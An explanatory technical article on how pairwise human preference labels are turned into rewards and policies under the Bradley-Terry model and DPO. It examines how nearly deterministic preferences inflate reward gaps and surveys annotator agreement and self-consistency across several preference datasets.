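# Nearly deterministic human preference labels and their effect on Bradley-Terry and DPO training

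## How pairwise preferences become a reward and a policy

Preference training adjusts a language model that has already learned to predict text, so that it produces responses people like better. The training data consist of many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a second model that gives every response a numerical score, its reward, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both are in current use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists DPO and reinforcement learning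 among the three main techniques of modern post-training.

Reward model training and DPO both usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the share of people who prefer one response to another into a difference between the two responses' rewards. This difference grows without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent. How often do people agree that strongly, and how often do labels look that certain only because a single person gave one? How do very large reward differences affect reward models and models trained with DPO?

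### Collecting a pair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt by preference. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

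More commonly, the annotator sees two responses and marks a point on a scale between them, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants chose among five options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Other protocols don't allow ties, such as the one in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where 16 annotators compared long research reports. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority vote set the label.

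Whatever the annotator saw, the training record usually contains only the prompt, the preferred or "chosen" response, and the other, "rejected" one. Lambert notes that an early project used an eight-point scale but still reduced the answers to a binary signal before fitting its reward model. The record doesn't include how strong the preference was or how many people expressed it, which is often just one. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four annotations for each of its roughly 10,000 pairs, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) likewise expects one annotation per pair, or at most a few.

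A "chosen" response is only the better of the two in its pair, and both may be wrong. Ties tend to be removed before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that DPO in its original form cannot use them, and that developers commonly discard pairs whose responses are of similar quality.

The judge can be a model instead of a person. In the first DPO stage of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open family of models, an AI judge scored several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response was recorded as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, which produced 245,898 pairs. *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models from Mistral, generates two new responses during training, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss uses these probabilities instead of a hard winner and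 loser. Most pipelines and the standard mathematics still use hard labels.

### From preference probabilities to rewards

For a prompt with two responses, A and B, the preference probability p is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. Azar, Rowland and colleagues define it this way in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), so the randomness comes from which annotator answers. If 70 per cent of the relevant population would pick A, p is 0.7, even if every individual is sure of their own choice. Each label is then like one toss of a weighted coin, recorded as 1 for A and 0 for B. The observed frequency is the share of collected labels that favour A, so with one label per pair it can only be 0 or 1.

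The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, assumes that each response has a reward r and that

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Chess players will know the same idea from Elo ratings, which differ only in their scale. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Solving for it gives

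r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)),

the logit of p, with log meaning the natural logarithm. The fraction inside is the odds of A over B.

| Preference probability p | Odds of A over B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | about 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | no finite odds | infinite |

Towards the bottom of the table, small changes in agreement produce large changes in the reward gap. Raising agreement from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the gap, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though fewer than 1% of people have changed their preference.

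The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, which is a strong assumption because it forces reward gaps to add up. If nine in ten people prefer A to B and nine in ten prefer B to C, each gap is about 2.2, so the gap between A and C must be about 4.4. The model then predicts that almost 99 per cent of people prefer A to C, whether or not anybody has compared them.

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the gaps between them nor the predicted probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Because such a shift doesn't affect preferences, Ouyang and colleagues could shift their reward model so that responses written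 by their own contractors scored zero on average. Comparisons do constrain the size of each gap, because changing it changes the predicted probability. Doubling all the rewards, for example, widens a gap of 2.2 to 4.4 and raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 90 per cent to nearly 99.

Nobody observes the rewards, so a reward model has to learn them from the triples. It is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For each pair, training lowers the logistic loss

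loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label the annotator actually gave. A gap of zero costs 0.693. If the chosen response leads by 1.0 the loss is 0.313, and if it trails by 1.0 the loss is 1.313.

This loss has a property that explains its popularity. Suppose many annotators label the same pair and a fraction p of them choose A. For a reward gap d, the average loss is

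−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero exactly where σ(d) = p, that is, where the gap equals the logit of p. Labels that split nine to one pull the gap towards 2.2: the nine push it up, the one pushes it down, and the forces balance there. If real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Azar and colleagues note, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

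### From rewards to a policy

In this literature a language model that generates responses goes by the name of a policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability that it produces response y to the prompt at hand. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the same model after it has learned to imitate good example responses. The aim in RLHF is a policy with high reward that stays close to this starting point:

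maximise (average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number β (tau in Azar and colleagues' notation) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on responses like those of the reference policy and may score very different ones inaccurately. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep their policy from over-optimising the reward model.

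This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one for the given prompt. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the solution and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this expression for r(y) into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

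A toy case with only two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, shows what β does. The reference policy gives A a probability of 25 per cent and B 75 per cent, and A's reward is higher by 1.0. The best policy produces A about 48 per cent of the time when β is 1, about 71 per cent when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1. A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z by summing over them all. RLHF gets around this by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

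### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the rearranged equation makes this second stage unnecessary. It expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it, and the only part that nobody can compute, β log Z, is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two such rewards. Subtract one from the other and β log Z disappears:

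r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)).

Now replace the unknown optimal policy π* with the policy in training, π, and put the right-hand side into the logistic loss. The result is the DPO loss for one triple:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ).

The implicit reward of response y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely. DPO fits the Bradley-Terry model using this implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. The loss for each pair is computed from the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained and reference policies, so the training loop does not have to generate any text.

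Nothing is lost in the substitution, at least on paper. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, Rafailov and colleagues prove, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has this form. And if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model has reached its own optimum, RLHF and DPO share the same best policy. Chen and colleagues write that policy directly in terms of p:

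π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the exponent is 10. A preference that 60 per cent of people share multiplies the relative probability of A by about 58. The change per token is small, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A factor of 58 changes a log-probability by about 4, or 0.02 per token over 200 tokens.

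### One pair from label to loss

Suppose a parent asks for an explanation of the tides that a seven-year-old can follow. Response A compares the sea to water in a tilted bowl, while response B is accurate but reads like an encyclopedia. One annotator picks A, so the record contains the prompt, A as the chosen response, and B as the rejected response. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that the reference policy assigns log-probabilities of −120 to A and −110 to B, so B was initially more likely. These numbers are invented, but a training program does the same arithmetic.

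| | Start of training | Some steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | −120 | −116 |
| Log-probability of B | −110 | −114 |
| Log-ratio to the reference policy, A and B | 0 and 0 | +4 and −4 |
| Implicit reward, A and B | 0 and 0 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
| Reward gap | 0 | 0.8 |
| Modelled preference probability | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the modelled probability that A is preferred is one half for any pair of responses. Each training step then adjusts the policy to raise the log-probability of A relative to that of B. The strength of the adjustment is β times the modelled probability that B is preferred. That probability falls as the gap between the implicit rewards widens, from 0.50 at first to 0.31 in the right-hand column, so the adjustments become weaker.

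In the right-hand column, the policy still makes B about seven times as likely as A. The implicit reward measures how much the policy has changed a response's probability relative to the reference policy, so a response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two. A separate reward model that scored A at 1.3 and B at 0.5 would have the same gap of 0.8 and the same loss of 0.371.

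The same log-probabilities give a different reward gap when β changes. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 in their summarisation experiments. At that value, the gap in the right-hand column would be 4.0, the modelled probability 0.98 and the loss 0.018. If nine in ten parents would choose A, the correct reward gap is 2.2. At a β of 0.1, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 22 to produce that gap, and so far they differ by 8.

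## What it means for a preference to be nearly deterministic

A preference is nearly deterministic when its preference probability is close to 0 or 1. For the pair of answers about the tides, the preference probability is 0.9, because nine in ten parents would choose the answer with the tilted bowl. The observed frequency is 1, because the only annotator chose that answer. The half-trained model assigns it a fitted probability of 0.69. The observed frequency and the fitted probability can be close to 1 even when the preference probability isn't.

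Papers do not consistently separate these meanings. Azar and colleagues warn about "deterministic or nearly deterministic" preferences, and their argument applies both to a response that everybody prefers and to one that merely won every comparison in a small sample.

Even with unlimited data, the fitted probability can differ from the true preference probability, because there may be no set of rewards that reproduces the true probabilities exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then selects the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs. With a finite dataset, training selects the model closest to the observed frequencies instead.

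A fitted probability can also be high where people are undecided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, ran a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on pairs of responses, each labelled by four people. Where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84. Where most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 0.76.

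### Strong agreement and consistent order

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. This does not depend on how many people agree. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The odds multiply, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so 69 per cent prefer A to C. The majority preferences are transitive, but none is nearly deterministic.

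Preferences can also be fully deterministic without fitting any set of rewards. A judge might always pick A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, lists both differences between annotators and cycles like this one as violations of the Bradley-Terry model.

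The Bradley-Terry model requires a consistent order and also requires reward gaps to add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how I. J. Good derived the model from this additivity requirement in 1955. Ordinary populations can violate it when preferences are nearly deterministic. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer A to B, 99 per cent prefer B to C, and every individual's ranking is consistent. The 1 per cent who prefer B to A and the 1 per cent who prefer C to B may be different people, and all of them may prefer C to A. Then 98 per cent prefer A to C, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3.9, whereas the model predicts a gap of 9.2, or odds of 9,801 to 1.

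### How little a unanimous pair proves

Nobody can observe p directly, so the evidence for a nearly deterministic preference is usually a run of identical labels. Short runs are weak evidence. If p is 0.8 and five annotators answer independently, all five choose A with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even though one person in five disagrees.

If n labels all favour A, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on p, the probability that a label favours A, is the value that solves pⁿ = 0.05. At any lower p, all n labels would favour A less than 5 per cent of the time.

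| Labels, all for A | Chance of this if p = 0.8 | Lowest compatible p | Reward gap at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.37 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 299 | almost 0 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

In every row, the observed frequency is 1 and its logit is infinite. A single label for A is compatible with 19 people in 20 preferring B, and five unanimous labels barely establish that a majority prefers A. Showing that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 labels if all of them favor A, or 473 if one favors B. Showing that p is at least 0.999 takes 2,995 unanimous labels.

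These figures depend on the annotators being a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. Few projects employ enough annotators to test a claim of 99 per cent agreement on even one pair. Even if all of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors had compared the same two responses and agreed, p could still have been as low as 0.93. The contractors also worked from shared instructions, which may have made their judgments more alike than the public's.

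The reward gap is hardest to measure when agreement is highest. Almost a century ago, Louis Thurstone warned in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable and should not receive equal weight. If 99 of a pair's 100 labels favour A and one of them switches to B, the estimated gap drops from 4.6 to 3.9, whereas the same switch when 55 labels favour A lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.16.

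### What an average agreement rate leaves open

Researchers often summarise a dataset by how frequently two annotators choose the same response. If every pair has the same p, both annotators choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Writing a for the agreement rate and solving for the larger value of p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 73 per cent therefore implies a p of about 0.84 and a reward gap of about 1.7. On this reading, the dataset contains no nearly deterministic preferences.

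An average agreement rate of 73 per cent doesn't determine how many pairs are nearly deterministic, because p can vary between pairs. If every pair has the same p, a 73 per cent average means that no pair is near-unanimous. But the average is also 73 per cent if everyone agrees on 46 per cent of the pairs and the other 54 per cent are coin flips, since two annotators will agree on about half of the coin flips.

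More labels per pair would tell these datasets apart. With five, the expected results are:

| How five labels divide | Every pair at p = 0.84 | 46% certain, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 42% | 49% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 34% |

A population where every pair has p = 0.84 and a mixture of certain pairs and coin flips can produce nearly the same share of unanimous pairs. They can be distinguished by counting the pairs with a single dissenter, because the first population produces many of these and the mixture produces few.

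An analyst can estimate the distribution of p across the dataset from such counts, even though no single pair has enough labels to reveal its own p. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that with t labels per pair, the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Two labels per pair therefore determine the agreement rate but not the shape of the distribution. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t) in the recovered values of p, however many pairs there are. For five labels that is 0.05, the difference between 0.94 and 0.99. A fitted distribution can therefore show that strong agreement is common without showing whether it is strong enough to justify a very large reward gap.

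The fitted distribution also affects how likely a unanimous pair is to be certain. In the mixed dataset above, 93 per cent of the pairs with five identical labels are certain, but in the uniform dataset none are. Tian and colleagues give an extreme example. If you toss thousands of coins twice each, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and half one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, including those that landed heads both times.

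Few public datasets allow this kind of analysis. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different pools of annotators, had to exclude PRISM because it has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 because its standard release contains only combined scores. However, Zhang and colleagues released HelpSteer2's individual annotations. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotations per pair and MultiPref has four, which is enough for a rough distribution.

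### Noise or a lasting split

Suppose the probability p that a randomly chosen annotator picks A over B is 0.9. Every annotator might pick A nine times in ten, or nine tenths of annotators might always pick A while the rest always pick B. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward gap of 2.2 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

In one derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, described by Hamilton and colleagues, a judge perceives the strength of each item with a random error and picks whichever seems stronger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The errors don't have to be redrawn for every judgement. If they are drawn once per person and represent fixed personal tastes, the share of people who choose one item over another is the same.

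Thurstone noticed the same ambiguity in his own model, which assumes normally distributed errors. He used one equation both for a single observer judging a pair many times and for a group whose members each judge it once. He thought it was safe to extend the equation from one person to a group "if the group is not split in some curious way". A group in which some people want short answers and others want long ones could be split in this way.

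*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between A and B reveal the average preference but nothing about its source. An even split could come from annotators who answer at random, from two opposed camps, or from people who find the responses equally good but have to choose one. Collecting more labels of this kind can't distinguish between these cases.

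Asking the same people again separates noise from opposed camps. At a p of 0.9, two different annotators disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whatever the cause. If the cause is noise that affects everyone equally, one annotator asked twice also gives conflicting answers 18 per cent of the time. If the cause is a fixed split, each annotator gives the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a general measure. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then average each person's answers to the pair. The variance of these averages between people is twice the difference between the two disagreement rates. A project can find the people with no preference only if it lets annotators say so.

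Individuals are far from deterministic when researchers repeat the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of them. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called a response "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". If every participant had the same probability of choosing their usual favourite on every pair, and there were no ties, 68 per cent agreement would imply a probability of 0.8. The sample was small and the responses drew on personal memories, so the figure may not apply to ordinary prompts.

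Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also found instability in PRISM's ratings, where one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak but real preference, worth training on. The same 75 per cent could also come from someone with no opinion, or from someone reacting to the wording or to which response came first. A model of random error treats all these cases alike.

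People can also be consistent in their own judgements and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and their ratings never moved by more than one point when they saw a pair again. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, between 0.33 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Similarity judgements may be more consistent than preferences, though. For preferences, Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs, classified the reasons for disagreement, and concluded that most of it reflects individual taste rather than error, with over 75 per cent involving things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. This shows that people had grounds to differ, but without repeated questions it can't show that each person would make the same choice again.

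When p is 0.99, the meaning of the reward gap depends on where the remaining 1 per cent comes from. If one person in a hundred really prefers B, the gap of 4.6 describes the population's preferences. If everyone prefers A but annotators click the wrong button once in a hundred times, the gap is still 4.6, but it measures how often they misclick. Halving the error rate would then raise the gap to 5.3, and eliminating errors would make it infinite, even though nobody's opinion of either response had changed.

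## How often annotators agree

If every pair in a dataset had a preference probability of 0.99, two annotators would pick the same response 98 per cent of the time. People who compare ordinary chatbot responses usually agree only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. A dataset with average agreement in that range could still contain many near-unanimous pairs, so datasets with several labels per pair are the most useful.

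### Two datasets with several labels per pair

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual annotations behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and either marked one as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

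They call preferences "diverging" when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

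The remaining 61 and 76 per cent include pairs without a unanimous preference, such as those where three annotators chose A and the fourth called a tie, everyone called a tie, or two annotators slightly preferred A and two slightly preferred B. Diverging pairs also need not be evenly split. If the preference probability is 0.9, at least one of four annotators who must choose will dissent 34 per cent of the time.

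Both datasets also score low on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Disagreement here means the average squared distance between two annotators' labels, so on a five-point scale, labels at opposite ends count 16 times as much as labels one point apart. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On average, two people judging the same pair in MultiPref therefore disagree 73 per cent as much as they would by chance. Kappa depends on the mix of labels in a dataset, so unlike a plain agreement rate, it can't be converted into a preference probability.

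### How many pairs are unanimous

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* reports that on 27.6 per cent of the pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' verdict differed from the experts' on 23.6 per cent of those pairs, so all four annotators gave the same verdict (A, B or a tie) on about 21 per cent of all pairs. Another 39 per cent diverge, which leaves roughly 40 per cent that are neither unanimous nor diverging.

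This count limits how common nearly deterministic preferences can be. If at least 99 per cent of annotators would choose the same response, four annotators will all choose it at least 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴). Such pairs can make up at most about 22 per cent of MultiPref, because a larger share would have produced more unanimous pairs than the dataset contains. For agreement of 95 per cent or more, the limit is 26 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, since the 21 per cent of pairs that are unanimous include ties and pairs where the annotators agreed by chance.

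In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators independently gave each sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.2 per cent of samples, exactly two agreed on 52.5 per cent, and all three differed on 8.3 per cent. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on 6.25 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, at most 40 per cent of the samples can have a label that 99 per cent of annotators would choose.

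Neither dataset gives a lower limit. If 72 per cent of annotators favoured one label on every *SocialArena* sample and the rest favoured another, three annotators would still all agree on about 39 per cent of samples.

Datasets with more labels per pair could narrow this range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Most comparisons in OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries have only one label, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) extracted 3,217 pairs with at least two labels each and an average of 7.6. Ten matching labels are weak evidence about a single pair, but counting unanimous votes across thousands of pairs would give a much better idea of how common strong agreement is.

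### Plain agreement rates, and experts against the public

Early RLHF projects reported how often two people chose the same response. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, the company's own researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73 per cent among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77 per cent among a separate group who had not. Also in 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness data only about 63 per cent of the time.

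Newer figures are not dramatically higher. In *TaP* (2025), a project to generate preference data in many languages, three doctoral students compared Chinese responses and could call a tie. They agreed almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with a usual range of 60 to 75 per cent. If every pair had the same preference probability p and nobody had called a tie, 80 per cent agreement would correspond to p = 0.89 and a reward gap of about 2.1.

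Agreement also depends on who a project hires. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave 209 pairs of responses to a group of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training and a group hired from the general public. Each group judged the first response better than, equal to or worse than the second. The groups gave the same judgement on 70 per cent of pairs and opposite judgements on 4.5 per cent. On the other 25.5 per cent, one group saw a difference and the other did not. Among only "better" and "worse" judgements, agreement rose to 77 per cent and opposite judgements to 6.5 per cent.

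The larger comparison in *Whose Gold?* supports the same conclusion. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. The study also compared the creators of MT-Bench, a chatbot test, with experts they had recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time. The rate becomes very uncertain if pairs that split a group are included. For MultiPref, it then ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on how the analyst breaks ties.

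Outright reversals of preference between experts and the public are fairly rare, but too common to assume that a unanimous group represents everyone. A pair of responses can have a preference probability near 1 among experts and near 0 among crowdworkers. If a project hires only experts, its data won't show this disagreement, however many labels it collects.

### What people disagree about

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

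| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
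| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model gave 356 words of considerations and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators can also disagree about what the user wanted when a prompt is underspecified. When a prompt asked for a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server's strengths and the other displayed a command prompt for input. Refusals cause much more disagreement in MultiPref than in the other dataset, probably because some MultiPref prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

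Classifying the causes of disagreement takes judgement. The three raters' agreement on the full set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so the individual percentages are approximate, but the overall pattern is clear enough. More careful annotators might catch more errors, but they would still disagree on questions such as how long an answer should be.

Some disagreement may also arise because people have to choose between two responses when they would happily accept either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts on locally contentious subjects. Three participants judged each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one response, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a single winner.

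This result shows that people often find more than one response acceptable, but not that they agree on which ones. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each acceptance had been random and independent, with that same probability, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, almost exactly the share Chua and colleagues found. The result therefore doesn't establish their interpretation that several responses each had a real consensus behind them.

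### Whether people agree with themselves

If nearly everyone agrees about a pair, individuals must also be consistent about it. At a preference probability of 0.99, two different annotators disagree 2 per cent of the time, and one annotator who judges the pair twice switches sides at most that often on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice only 68 per cent of the time.

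The largest recent check on self-consistency used ratings instead of pairwise choices. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, in which people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a prompt is, both on 100-point scales. They looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency because 15 points is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

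By this standard, 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56 per cent of their comparisons in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. PRISM's overall rate can be so far below its median annotator's rate only if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the comparisons, so neither figure alone describes a typical label.

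The 36 per cent for PluriHarms overstates the problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point difference may be a correct judgement. The other three pairs are a better test because their prompts meant the same thing. On those, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other words.

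These rates can't be converted into a rate of flipped preference labels. Someone who rates both responses 20 points lower on the second day still prefers the same one, but someone who finds two responses nearly equal might switch after a shift of three points. The inconsistency also doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

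People tend to agree with themselves more than with each other, although the two studies cited here collected ratings, not preferences. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave duplicate questions the same score 82 per cent of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.69 within annotators and 0.59 between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators' repeated similarity ratings were always within one point of their original ratings, but two different annotators' ratings were that close only 78 to 84 per cent of the time.

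*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read the two responses before choosing. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice, a sign of hesitation, were more likely to disagree with other annotators. The training data records only their final choice, so it doesn't distinguish them from annotators who decided at once.

### Where labels are close to certain

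Labels come closest to certainty when an answer key decides them. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions to each problem in a mathematical training set and labelled correct solutions +1 and incorrect ones −1. Checking the same solution again gives the same label, so a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution has a fixed winner, set by the rule rather than by a population of annotators. People who judge by eye can miss mistakes or weigh them differently, which is why the table above lists errors among the causes of disagreement.

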